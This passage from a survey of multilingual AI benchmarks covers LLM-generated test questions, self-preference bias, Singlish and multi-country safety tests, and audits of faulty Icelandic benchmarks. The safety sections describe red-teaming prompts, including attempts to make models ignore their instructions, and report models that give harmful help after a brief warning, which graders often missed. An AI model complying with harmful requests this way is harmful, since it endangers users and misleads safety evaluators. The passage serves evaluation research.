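Adaptation has improved too. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to localise English-sourced sentences for Cultivar. Annotators kept 70% of the localised sentences unchanged, edited about 28%, and reverted to the original for fewer than 2%. The number kept unchanged ranged from 193 of 200 in Filipino to one of 200 for Hindi sentences set in Germany. Each place had only one annotator, so some of this range may come from differences in how strict they were. Adapting a sentence is also easier than adapting a question, which needs one right answer and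 several wrong ones.

### Sameness across languages

Newer models may write better questions without writing more varied ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that LLMs often repeat themselves when answering open-ended questions, and that different models give similar answers. If several models tend to write about the same animal, using all of them won't remove the repetition.

Davey and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models in 13 languages. The embeddings of two answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 when the answers came from one model, 0.75 when they came from two models and 0.66 when they came from two people. Four-character sequences also repeated more within a model than between people, so the result doesn't depend on embeddings.

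*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the similarity in the original study arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. This objection applies less to the results of Davey and colleagues, because they compared models with people answering the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some similarity remained after allowing for the shared prompt, and that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. That fits the Indonesian experiment, where each concept on the list acted as a different prompt.

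None of the 13 languages was Indonesian or Sundanese, but the Basque results are a warning for other languages with little digital text. Two models' Basque answers were less alike than two people's. Some small models produced incoherent text outside English, which lowered their similarity scores. Low similarity in a generated Sundanese test could therefore mean that the questions are varied or that many of them make no sense. Davey and colleagues also found that the better models handled a language, the more they tended to repeat themselves relative to people. As models improve in Sundanese, they may make fewer errors but repeat themselves more.

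### Do models score better on their own questions?

A model may have an advantage on a test it wrote. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this generator bias by having seven models write tests and then take them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. The bias is this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on a human-written one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore appear about 10% better than average on its own.

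Most of the bias came from wrong answers in the key. If a model writes 100 questions with ten wrong answers in the key, and makes the same ten mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100%, while a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. When Yuan and colleagues kept human questions but used each model's own answer key, the bias was 0.092 in mathematics. The model's choice of questions contributed only 0.025 and its wording 0.021. Having people check the answers should help much more than having them reword the questions.

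The bias can be larger in languages that models know less well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked three models to write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them ranked the translations. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
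|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, while the other two models gave it an average of 1.67, a bias of −0.55. When separate software judged the translations instead, Claude's bias shrank to −0.09. GPT-4.1's bias fell only from −0.29 to −0.24, so most of its advantage came from having written the texts.

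Repetition contributed to the bias. Each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, and 22% of Gemini's contained heavily repeated phrases. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. When separate software was the judge, the bias was smaller on the most varied texts for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

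From a second experiment, with chat prompts, Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is close to zero in English and Korean. That is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. Generating a test in a widely spoken language therefore does not reliably avoid the problem. But all three models ranked three much weaker open-weight models in the same order in Bemba, so a generated test may be good enough for comparing models that are far apart in ability, as long as neither of them wrote it.

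Mixing questions from several models also helps. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase one another's questions and correct one another's answers, then combined the tests, giving less weight to the tests that seemed most biased. The average correlation between scores on the generated tests and scores on human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated questions and was also tested on them, so its score on that set may be too high. A strong bias of this kind should make the GPT models gain more than other models when moving from the human questions to the generated ones, but they gained less than most. However, they already scored well on the human questions, so they had less room to improve.

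## Safety tests: generation, translation and human checking combined

Safety items are harder to translate than mathematics problems, which have the same answer in Tamil as in English if the translation keeps the numbers right. Each safety item pairs a text or request with a label of harmful or harmless. Researchers use these items to test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests or a filter flags harmful text. The label depends on how offensive the wording sounds, what local readers take it to mean and what the law forbids, all of which can change with the language.

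### How a label stops fitting

Speakers of Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, may say they will "jump down MRT track" (the metro line) after a bad exam. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common expression of frustration that most safety filters treat as a serious sign of self-harm. Yet their own labelling instructions give a very similar sentence as an example of suicidal thoughts, which suggests that even a team that knows the slang can find it hard to label consistently.

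The same instructions class attacks on someone's religion as hate but attacks on their sexuality as insults, because Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines don't list sexuality as a protected trait. Another country's law could require a different label for the same sentence. Copyright law also varies by country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) mentions a prompt about T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" meant to test respect for copyright. The prompt was invalid for the Canadian annotators because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

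Translation can also change how harmful a request is. In one Malay prompt from the same project, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it (*menyalin*). A model that agreed would look less safe in Malay than in English, although the Malay request was more innocent. LLM translators may soften offensive text because their developers trained them to avoid it. But Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, found that translation software of the time added offensive content in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the language. The rate tended to be highest in low-resource languages.

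### RabakBench: from forum comments to labelled texts

RabakBench tests safety filters on 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Researchers at GovTech (the Singapore government's technology agency) and the Singapore University of Technology and Design built it. Its labels cover hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct, and four of these categories have two levels of severity. About 77% of the texts carry at least one label.

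Most of the texts started as comments on local web forums. The team kept some as they were and used templates to turn others into requests that a chatbot might receive. LLMs wrote the remaining 293 texts. One model drafted a text, a filter classified it, and a second model suggested improvements. The process kept texts that the filter misclassified, including harmless ones that it flagged. A human reviewer then removed drafts that made no sense or didn't sound Singaporean.

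Models also assigned the labels. To choose them, Chua and colleagues had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 texts, then gave the same texts to six LLMs. They compared each model with each person in turn, using the other five people as the standard. The model won a text if its labels matched those five people's at least as well as the sixth person's labels did. Its score was

ρ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₆) / 6

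where ρ₁ is the share of texts on which it won against the first person, and so on. Ties count as wins, which makes the test fairly lenient. If the model and all six people agree on 40 of the 50 texts, the model scores at least 0.8 however badly it does on the other ten.

The three best models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team also measured their agreement with the human consensus using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

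κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 85% of judgments and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.5 = 0.70. The three models scored between 0.68 and 0.72, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The models then labelled the whole set by majority vote. The vote is probably more accurate than any one model, but the paper gives no kappa for it. Fifty texts are also too few to show how well the models recognise the rarer categories.

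### Choosing and checking the translations

For each target language, professional linguists chose translations of 20 Singlish sentences in three rounds. They first picked from three LLM translations or wrote their own, then narrowed the choice to two and finally to one. The final selection included nine LLM translations in Chinese, nine in Tamil and only two in Malay, where the linguists preferred colloquial spellings that kept the tone of the original. Agreement in the last round was 67% for Chinese, 60% for Tamil and 54.5% for Malay. Choosing at random between two options would give about 50% agreement, so many of the final choices must have been close.

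GPT-4o mini translated the whole set, with these reference translations as examples in its prompt. The team had picked this model mainly by cosine similarity of embeddings, comparing the original Singlish with the translation and with a version translated back into Singlish. People then rated 200 of the finished translations per language from 1 to 5, along with the 20 references.

| Language | Similarity of references to the Singlish | Similarity after translating back (GPT-4o mini) | Human rating, GPT-4o mini | Human rating, references |
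|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66.6 | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 72.9 | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 30.8 | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The automatic measures were of little use in Tamil. Direct similarity was very low even for translations that linguists had approved, so the embedding network probably represents Tamil poorly. Back-translation scores were higher for Tamil than for the other two languages, although people rated the Tamil translations the worst. Neither measure was designed to detect a change in offensiveness.

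Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they may have been strict, since they gave the reference translations just 3.30. But they rated GPT-4o mini's translations 0.8 points lower than the references. Chua and colleagues point out that Singlish borrows many words from Hokkien and Malay, and that its slang and swearing often have no direct Tamil equivalent.

The team copied the Singlish labels to all the translations, and the paper reports no relabelling by Chinese, Malay or Tamil speakers. A rating of 2.49 doesn't show how many Tamil labels are wrong, because a clumsy sentence can still be a clear threat. Having Tamil speakers label a sample without seeing the original labels would give an estimate, but it wouldn't add the insults and threats that Tamil speakers themselves use, since every text began in Singlish.

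### Filter scores by language

The table shows F1 for deciding whether a text is harmful, for six of the 13 filters.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
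| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

Most of the 13 filters did worst in Tamil. Some scored near zero and evidently don't work in that language. Poor translation can't explain those scores, because other filters flagged many of the same Tamil texts. AWS Bedrock also scored 0.6 in Chinese, where raters liked the translations. But bad translations could easily account for gpt-oss-safeguard's 5-point drop from Singlish to Tamil.

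LlamaGuard 4 and Qwen3Guard have higher overall scores in Tamil than in Singlish, but they seem to be worse at identifying specific kinds of harm. LlamaGuard 4's F1 falls from 54.9 in Singlish to 19.4 in Tamil for self-harm, and from 25.7 to 4.4 for violence. Qwen3Guard also does worse in most categories. The overall scores are probably higher because both filters flag more Tamil text of every kind. Since 77% of the texts are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than any average in the paper. The paper would be more useful if it also gave the share of harmless texts that each filter flags.

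Comparisons between filters have other problems. AWS Bedrock and LlamaGuard 3 were among the five filters used to select the 293 generated texts, which puts them at a disadvantage, like the models on IndQA's selection panel. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's categories as instructions, while the team had to match the other filters' categories to them. gpt-oss-safeguard may also benefit from agreeing with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that helped assign the labels. The published 95% intervals, such as 66.42 to 66.58 for AWS Bedrock in Singlish, are much too narrow for 1,341 texts. A realistic interval would extend about 2.5 points either side.

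Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3 on RabakBench with its 86.1 on standard English tests. Most of that difference comes from Malay and Tamil. In Singlish, Singapore's local English, WildGuard scores 78.9, about 7 points lower than on the standard English tests.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* reuses a sample of these texts as prompts for chatbots, including a career adviser and a physics tutor, and reports the share of harmful prompts that each model refuses.

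### The joint test by government institutes

AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test, led by Singapore, in the period up to February 2025. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The institutes used both people and software to translate the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

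The translators had to leave names, numbers and computer code unchanged. This keeps the task intact but puts English names inside Farsi sentences, which are written from right to left. Part of the material was originally Japanese, and its Telugu version was translated from the English translation, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

Three languages had only partial translations. Cantonese had 148 prompts and Farsi 248, and the Telugu analysis covers two of the three source datasets. The Cantonese and Farsi sets did not include attempts to override instructions, on which models did worst in other languages, so overall scores in those two languages can't be compared with scores in French or Malay.

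Singapore gave the prompts to two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded every response as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Annotators at the institutes then graded the responses, and their grades took precedence over the model's. On average, they judged 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, and the rate in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English.

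Vij and colleagues report how often the model grader and the annotators disagreed:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These rates depend on what counts as disagreement. The French team found 3% disagreement on whether a response was acceptable and, for most of the prompts, 8% on whether it was a refusal. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation, but the grader often missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the response.

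The rates are also probably too low, because annotators could see the grader's verdict, and Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered their own after reading it. The low rate in Kiswahili is therefore weak evidence that the grader understood Kiswahili, especially since the Kenyan team describes refusals the grader missed and safe responses it marked as unsafe.

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 of the prompts:

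| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to the grader | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Responses that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also rejected by the grader | 41 | 11 |

The grader never rejected a response that people accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. It also reduced Model 2's lead from 12.8 points to 7.5. Across languages, disagreements most often involved responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, because the grader often treated the warning as enough.

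Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and sometimes changed their own earlier verdicts. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator, so nobody knows how much the scores in those languages depend on that person. IndQA's experts reduced this problem by writing criteria for each question, while the institutes mostly used general rules for each type of harm.

### Model, item or grader

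A low safety score in Telugu could mean that the model gave harmful help, that the translation changed the request, or that the grader misjudged the response. Testing these explanations requires changing one thing at a time.

The grader is the easiest to check, because people can regrade the same responses. In the Japanese results, the model and the prompts stayed the same, so the 10-point difference for Model 1 comes entirely from the grading. The human graders should not see the automatic verdict, and at least two should grade each response.

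Native speakers can check the translated prompts by labelling them before any model answers them. If translation has made a prompt harmless, the team can repair it and rerun the same model with the same grader. Vij and colleagues did not do this. They report that over 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses, not from the annotators' judgment. But a mistranslated prompt also produces a different response, so this figure doesn't separate the model's effect from the translation's.

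Any difference that remains is better evidence about the model, but it may reflect how well the model understands the language more than how cautious it is. Some Telugu responses were so hard to read that annotators could mark them as safe. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and another did so for half of the Cantonese prompts. A model that is harmless because it doesn't understand a request may become less safe as its Telugu improves. Safety scores should therefore be reported with the share of responses that were relevant, readable and in the right language.

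Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several grading models and instructions, and having people check borderline cases. They also suggest clearer rules, more than two labels, several annotators and repeated runs. The Malay team suggests agreeing in advance on how to translate words with strong connotations. This could have prevented the change from "forge" to "copy".

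The institutes adopted some of this advice in a later test of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used two model graders and kept the automatic verdicts separate from the annotators' main worksheet. One grader's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The rates were highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Keeping the verdicts separate may explain part of the increase in disagreement, but judging a series of actions is also harder than judging one answer.

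Translation could make a simulated tool fail, for example when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. For some harmless tasks, the scoring rules counted a technical failure as a failed safety test, so a translation mistake could lower the model's safety score.

The people who knew a language usually had little control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that Singapore ran the multilingual test on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide, while Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili responses. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, but the institutes leading the exercise supplied the scoring tools. No Indian institute took part in either test, although the agent test included Hindi and Telugu.

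## Icelandic: an error count across twelve benchmarks

Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but developers can test a model on native Icelandic text, human and machine translations of English tests, and LLM-written questions. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, presented at the LREC conference in May 2026, five researchers in Iceland and Switzerland sampled items from twelve of these sets and counted the faulty ones. The sets belong to the leaderboard of Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, and to EuroEval, an evaluation project that covers 18 European languages.

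### Samples, labels and agreement

The team drew about 10% of each set at random, up to a maximum of 250 items, for a total of 1,736. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, gave every item one of three labels:

- Valid: a sound item.
- Flawed: the item has errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
- Severely flawed: the answer is wrong, the item is badly broken, or the text is clearly or poorly machine-translated.

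Under the last definition, obvious machine translation is enough for the worst label even if a model could still work out the answer, so the definition partly determines the result. In some cases the annotators also knew that a set was machine-translated or LLM-generated, which they admit may have biased them.

To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does and is also 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here treats "valid" against "severely flawed" as a bigger disagreement than two neighbouring labels. These are the sets with the clearest results, averaged over the three annotators:

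| Test set | How it was made | Items sampled | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation, localised | 109 | 0.54 | None severely flawed |
| ARC (Miðeind) | Machine translation | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | LLM-generated, uncorrected | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| ARC (EuroEval) | Machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
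| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | None valid |

The auditors call the agreement on the last three sets questionable. This hardly matters for HellaSwag, because none of the three annotators called any of the 250 sampled items valid. They disagreed only about how bad the items were. The share of valid items in the whole set is therefore very likely below about 1.2%. The MMLU result is much less certain. Two valid items out of 28, for example, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

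The auditors recommend discarding the Icelandic version of HellaSwag. Miðeind doesn't use it, and EuroEval dropped it from its official tests when it added WinoGrande, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*, a copy of EuroEval's release notes. HellaSwag was also the worst-translated of the five tests that Thellmann and colleagues audited in 20 other European languages, so the problem isn't limited to Icelandic.

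WinoGrande's translators had more freedom than translation software normally does. According to the record for Miðeind's *Icelandic WinoGrande v1.0*, they left out or rewrote examples that didn't work in Icelandic. WinoGrande's items are also much shorter than HellaSwag's. Some of the difference in errors between the two benchmarks therefore comes from the source material, and human translators might have struggled with HellaSwag too.

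### Two translations of the same science questions

ARC-Challenge allows a closer comparison, because both Icelandic versions come from the same American school questions. The 35-point difference in valid items has a standard error of about 6 points, so sampling chance can't explain it. The auditors state that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both translations. If so, the difference must come from the instructions, how much of each item the model saw at once, or what the developers did with the output.

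The two ARC sets are weak evidence that process matters more than the choice of model until someone establishes where the EuroEval file came from. EuroEval's release notes list an Icelandic ARC from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet existed, and later record that EuroEval replaced it with Miðeind's own Claude translation because the quality was substantially higher. The auditors may have sampled the older file, and if so, they compared two translation systems as well as two processes. Some of the errors would fit an older system. One EuroEval question is just the word *gös* ("gases") written 399 times. Another, about which protist is a "bi-flagellate autotroph", leaves that phrase in English and translates "protist" as *mótefni*, which means "antibody".

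They are better evidence that a strong model alone isn't enough, since 45% of the items in Miðeind's version still had some fault. For instance, it translates "bi-flagellate" as *tvíflagella*, which is not an Icelandic word. Using a different translation system would probably have helped only a little at the time. In the 2024 round of WMT, people scored English-to-Icelandic translations from 0 to 100, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9, the best system 84.9 and human translators 93.1. Newer models may have narrowed the gap with human translators, but simple checks would have caught several of these faults with any model. EuroEval's code, for example, already skips very repetitive items, so the 399 gases probably never affected a score.

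Miðeind's process also introduced an error. The translator replaced most personal names with Icelandic ones, presumably because of its instructions, and Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson". The question describes a process that reduces the bacteria in milk and asks how it benefits people. A reader can still answer it, but the new name removes a useful clue and credits pasteurisation to a fictional person. An instruction to change only the names of fictional people might have prevented this.

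Changing the names in the questions also leaves their subject matter American. One ARC question, for example, is about why Nevada gets so little rain. The auditors doubt that Icelandic pupils should have to answer it, even if it is translated well.

### Generated questions with and without correction

IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA both contain questions that an LLM wrote from Wikipedia articles. The main difference is that a person corrected IcelandicQA.

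Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues (2025) built *WikiQA-IS* by giving GPT-4 Turbo 41,569 Wikipedia articles and 6,672 news stories and asking for a question and answer about Icelandic culture or history from each. The model also rated its question and the source text from 0 to 1. The team kept a pair only if both ratings were at least 0.7, which left 29% of the pairs from Wikipedia and 20% of those from the news. A spelling and grammar program then changed 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers.

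After the automatic steps, a native speaker with a linguistics degree reviewed some of the remaining pairs with the source text at hand. The reviewer kept 1,900 of 2,116 Wikipedia pairs (90%) and 100 of 274 news pairs (36%). Arnardóttir and colleagues take the 90% as a sign that the automatic steps worked well. But most of the kept pairs needed correction, from small spelling changes to substantial rewriting, so fewer than 1,000 of the 2,390 reviewed pairs (under 42%) were kept unchanged.

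MultiWikiQA covers more than 300 languages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote its questions. The only quality check the auditors could find was a fluency rating by crowd workers, who gave 150 Icelandic items an average of 2.68 out of 3. The raters had to ignore whether a question was answerable. One question comes with an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The listed answer is Salvör's parents, but the article mentions no Sigurjón, an error that a fluency rating can miss.

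The auditors found IcelandicQA much better than MultiWikiQA, although it still had some invalid items. The two sets were drafted with different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review. However, at most 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's drafts for IcelandicQA passed review unchanged, and under half of MultiWikiQA's items were valid. The two models' drafts may well have been about equally good, and the reviewer may well account for most of the difference between the sets.

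A second reviewer could start with the questions that models fail. Arnardóttir and colleagues tested 30 models, and 488 questions received no answer that the grader, GPT-4o, marked as even partly right. Nearly half of these were about people, compared with 35% of all the questions. The team attributes this to how rarely such names appear in training data. That is probably true of many of the names, but models would also fail a question if its reference answer were wrong.

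Human verification also covers only the version the person read. Only 375 of IcelandicQA's 2,000 answers appeared word for word in the source text, so EuroEval had an LLM rephrase answers for one version. For a multiple-choice version, GPT-4o wrote the wrong options, some of which were badly formatted at first. The multiple-choice version replaced ARC as EuroEval's official test of Icelandic knowledge. The auditors didn't assess it because EuroEval hadn't published it in that form.

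### A turkey among the countries

The reading test Belebele covers 122 language variants. Its makers say experts fluent in English and the target language translated it without machine translation. The Icelandic sample nevertheless had what the auditors call a rather low proportion of valid items.

The options in one question are meant to be countries or other political territories, but the correct answer, "Turkey", is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*. The auditors argue that no one fluent in both languages would make this mistake, and conclude that the translators used machine translation for at least some of the work.

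The example is persuasive, because anyone who read the options together would have seen that they were places. The low share of valid items is weaker evidence, since people can translate badly without software. *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets* (Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis et al., 2025) reports that when a leading translation company produced a Finnish version of ARC-Challenge, a significant part of the first delivery was poor. The company revised the whole set after a native speaker wrote detailed feedback. The Icelandic findings also don't show how the other Belebele translations were done.

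The turkey item favours models that know English. An Icelandic reader who knows no English would find no right answer, but a model can recognise the English word behind the mistake and choose the bird.

### Faults in native text

Several of the other sets use text that Icelanders wrote or spoke, but they have faults too. ScaLA tests whether a model can recognise a grammatical sentence. It uses existing sentences, some of them corrupted by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. The corrupted sentences were checked only in a Danish sample.

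The Icelandic sentences come mostly from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, which include notes on what happened in the chamber. One supposedly correct sentence is interrupted by the note *Forseti hringir* ("Speaker rings"), which records the bell that ends a member's time. In another item, the program that adds errors swapped the two words of that note. Deleting a word sometimes leaves a grammatical sentence, as when "in this bill" becomes "in this". Some of the original sentences were already ungrammatical. In all these cases, a model that judges the sentence correctly may be marked wrong.

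EuroEval also turned the Icelandic Error Corpus, a collection of proofread texts, into a grammar test. The test treats any sentence a proofreader corrected as ungrammatical, even if the correction was only stylistic. The auditors found 39 such corrections in their sample of 250. Miðeind's smaller test from the same corpus seems to avoid this problem by using only the relevant kinds of error.

NQiI, a set of Icelandic questions, was originally meant to train and test search systems. One entry pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with a text about Kim Jong-Un and an answer about him. In another, the question is when people first boiled tap water in Iceland, and the listed answer is that it boils at 100°C.

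Most of these faults arose when researchers converted native text into test items, and a native speaker reading a sample would have noticed many of them. Sometimes, however, a benchmark's design doesn't suit the language. The auditors cite GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias outside the two leaderboards. It needs pairs of translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation, but Icelandic normally uses one masculine noun for everyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented feminine forms to create the pairs. It also made up a word for a nuclear power plant operator, used it in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one. A newer Claude model checked the pairs, and Icelandic had the lowest accuracy of the languages included, at 86.75%. The auditors think the true figure is lower.

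### Can models read past the errors?

LLMs cope well with typos and clumsy grammar, so some of these faults may have little effect on scores. By mid-2025, the best model on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* scored 93.9% on Miðeind's ARC, although nearly half of the sampled items had a fault. It must have answered most of the faulty items correctly.

The auditors reply that how much errors matter depends on what the test is for. Real users make spelling mistakes, so mistakes in a set of natural questions do little harm as long as each question matches its answer. But ARC's questions were carefully written for schoolchildren, and the auditors see no good reason to test models on distorted versions that no native speaker would accept.

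They also consider a benchmark with 80% valid and 20% severely flawed items, which might still separate good models from bad ones if it were large enough. This can be put into numbers. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on sound four-option items and guess on the flawed ones. Their overall scores are

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77% and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25 = 69%

The better model still leads, but by 8 points instead of 10, and guessing adds noise. By the standard-error formula, the test would need about 2.4 times as many items to show the difference equally clearly. A larger test won't help if the flawed items favor one of the models, as the turkey question might.

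The auditors did not measure whether the faults change the ranking of models. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues did this in Finnish, with seven models and two translations of the same 1,172 ARC questions:

| Model | Human translation | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 41.4% | 36.9% |
| Poro 34B Chat | 39.7% | 39.1% |
| Viking 13B | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| Viking 7B | 36.3% | 32.6% |
| Ahma 7B | 35.8% | 32.7% |
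| Ahma 3B | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Ahma 3B Instruct | 32.3% | 31.0% |

The rank correlation is 0.89, and larger models beat smaller ones in both versions. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues conclude that machine translation is good enough for comparing Finnish models on short multiple-choice questions. But DeepL's version lowered Viking 13B's score by 5.8 points and Poro Chat's by only 0.6. The models were also weak by current standards, and DeepL's Finnish translations are probably better than the machine translations in Icelandic HellaSwag.

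Some bad translations led to correct answers. In a question about chameleons, DeepL used the Finnish verb for human hunting, and Poro Chat answered correctly. Poro Chat answered incorrectly when the human translator used the correct verb for predators, probably because that verb is rarer.

The auditors mainly worry that developers will use faulty benchmarks to improve their models, and so train them towards unnatural Icelandic. The Finnish results may hint at a similar effect. Poro Chat, trained partly on machine-translated instructions, beat the original Poro on DeepL's version and lost to it on the human one. Both differences are only about 2 points, so they could be due to chance.

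The auditors of the Icelandic benchmarks have published their data, so researchers could run a first test of how faulty items affect model rankings without any new annotation. They would score models separately on the valid and faulty items in each sample. With about 112 items from each ARC set, the test would detect only large differences, but that might be enough to decide which sets most need repair.

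## MultiLoKo: local questions and translated questions in 31 languages

A native exam and a translated MMLU differ in subject, format and difficulty as well as origin, so comparing them doesn't show how translation alone affects a score. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), from Meta, reduced this problem by keeping the format constant. Native speakers wrote short factual questions in 31 languages under one set of rules. People and software then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the other languages' questions into English. The Hugging Face file list for *multiloko* includes Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Urdu and Indonesian, but not Tamil, Greek or any sub-Saharan African language.

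### From Wikipedia page to question

The team built the questions for each language as follows:

1. They took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in the language from 2016 to 2021 and cut out passages of about 3,000 characters.
2. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (known only in one town or region) to 5 (known worldwide). The team dropped topics rated above 3. (An appendix gives the cut-off the wrong way round.)
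3. Native speakers wrote challenging questions, each with one short answer. The answer had to draw on several parts of the passage and be unlikely to change over time.
4. Native speakers from a different company reviewed the questions and repaired small faults.
5. Two more people answered each question with the passage in front of them. The team dropped the question if either of them disputed the listed answer.

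The last step shows that the answer follows from the passage, but not how many speakers of the language would know it unaided. The paper reports no score for people answering the questions unaided.

Each language has 500 questions, half public and half secret. The secret questions come from less visited pages. The 11 models averaged 24% on the public half and 21% on the secret half. The results below come from the public half, so each score is based on 250 questions.

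With the translations, the full design looks like this:

| Questions written in | Asked as written | Translated by people | Translated by Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 30 other languages | In that language | Into English | Into English |
| English | In English | Into the 30 other languages | Into the 30 other languages |

A model tested in Hindi therefore answers questions that Hindi speakers wrote and two translations of the English questions. It also answers the Hindi speakers' questions translated into English.

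The English questions went through the same filter for local topics, so many are about things that mainly interest English speakers. MMLU's questions were not selected this way, so results for MultiLoKo's translated questions may not hold for a translated MMLU.

### The locality effect and its sign

The locality effect compares the two kinds of question in the same language:

locality effect = score on translated English questions − score on local questions

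Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of the 250 English questions translated into Hindi (38%) and 75 of the 250 questions that Hindi speakers wrote (30%). The locality effect is then +8 points. A team that used only the translated test would overestimate how well the model answers local questions in Hindi.

One section of the paper defines the effect as above, but the summary table and a chart caption subtract in the opposite order. The results use the opposite order, because the published averages give the model ranking the paper describes only when subtracted that way. All figures here are converted to translated minus local.

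The next table combines the paper's averages for each model. The "local" column includes the English questions.

| Model | Local | English, human translation | English, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 33.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
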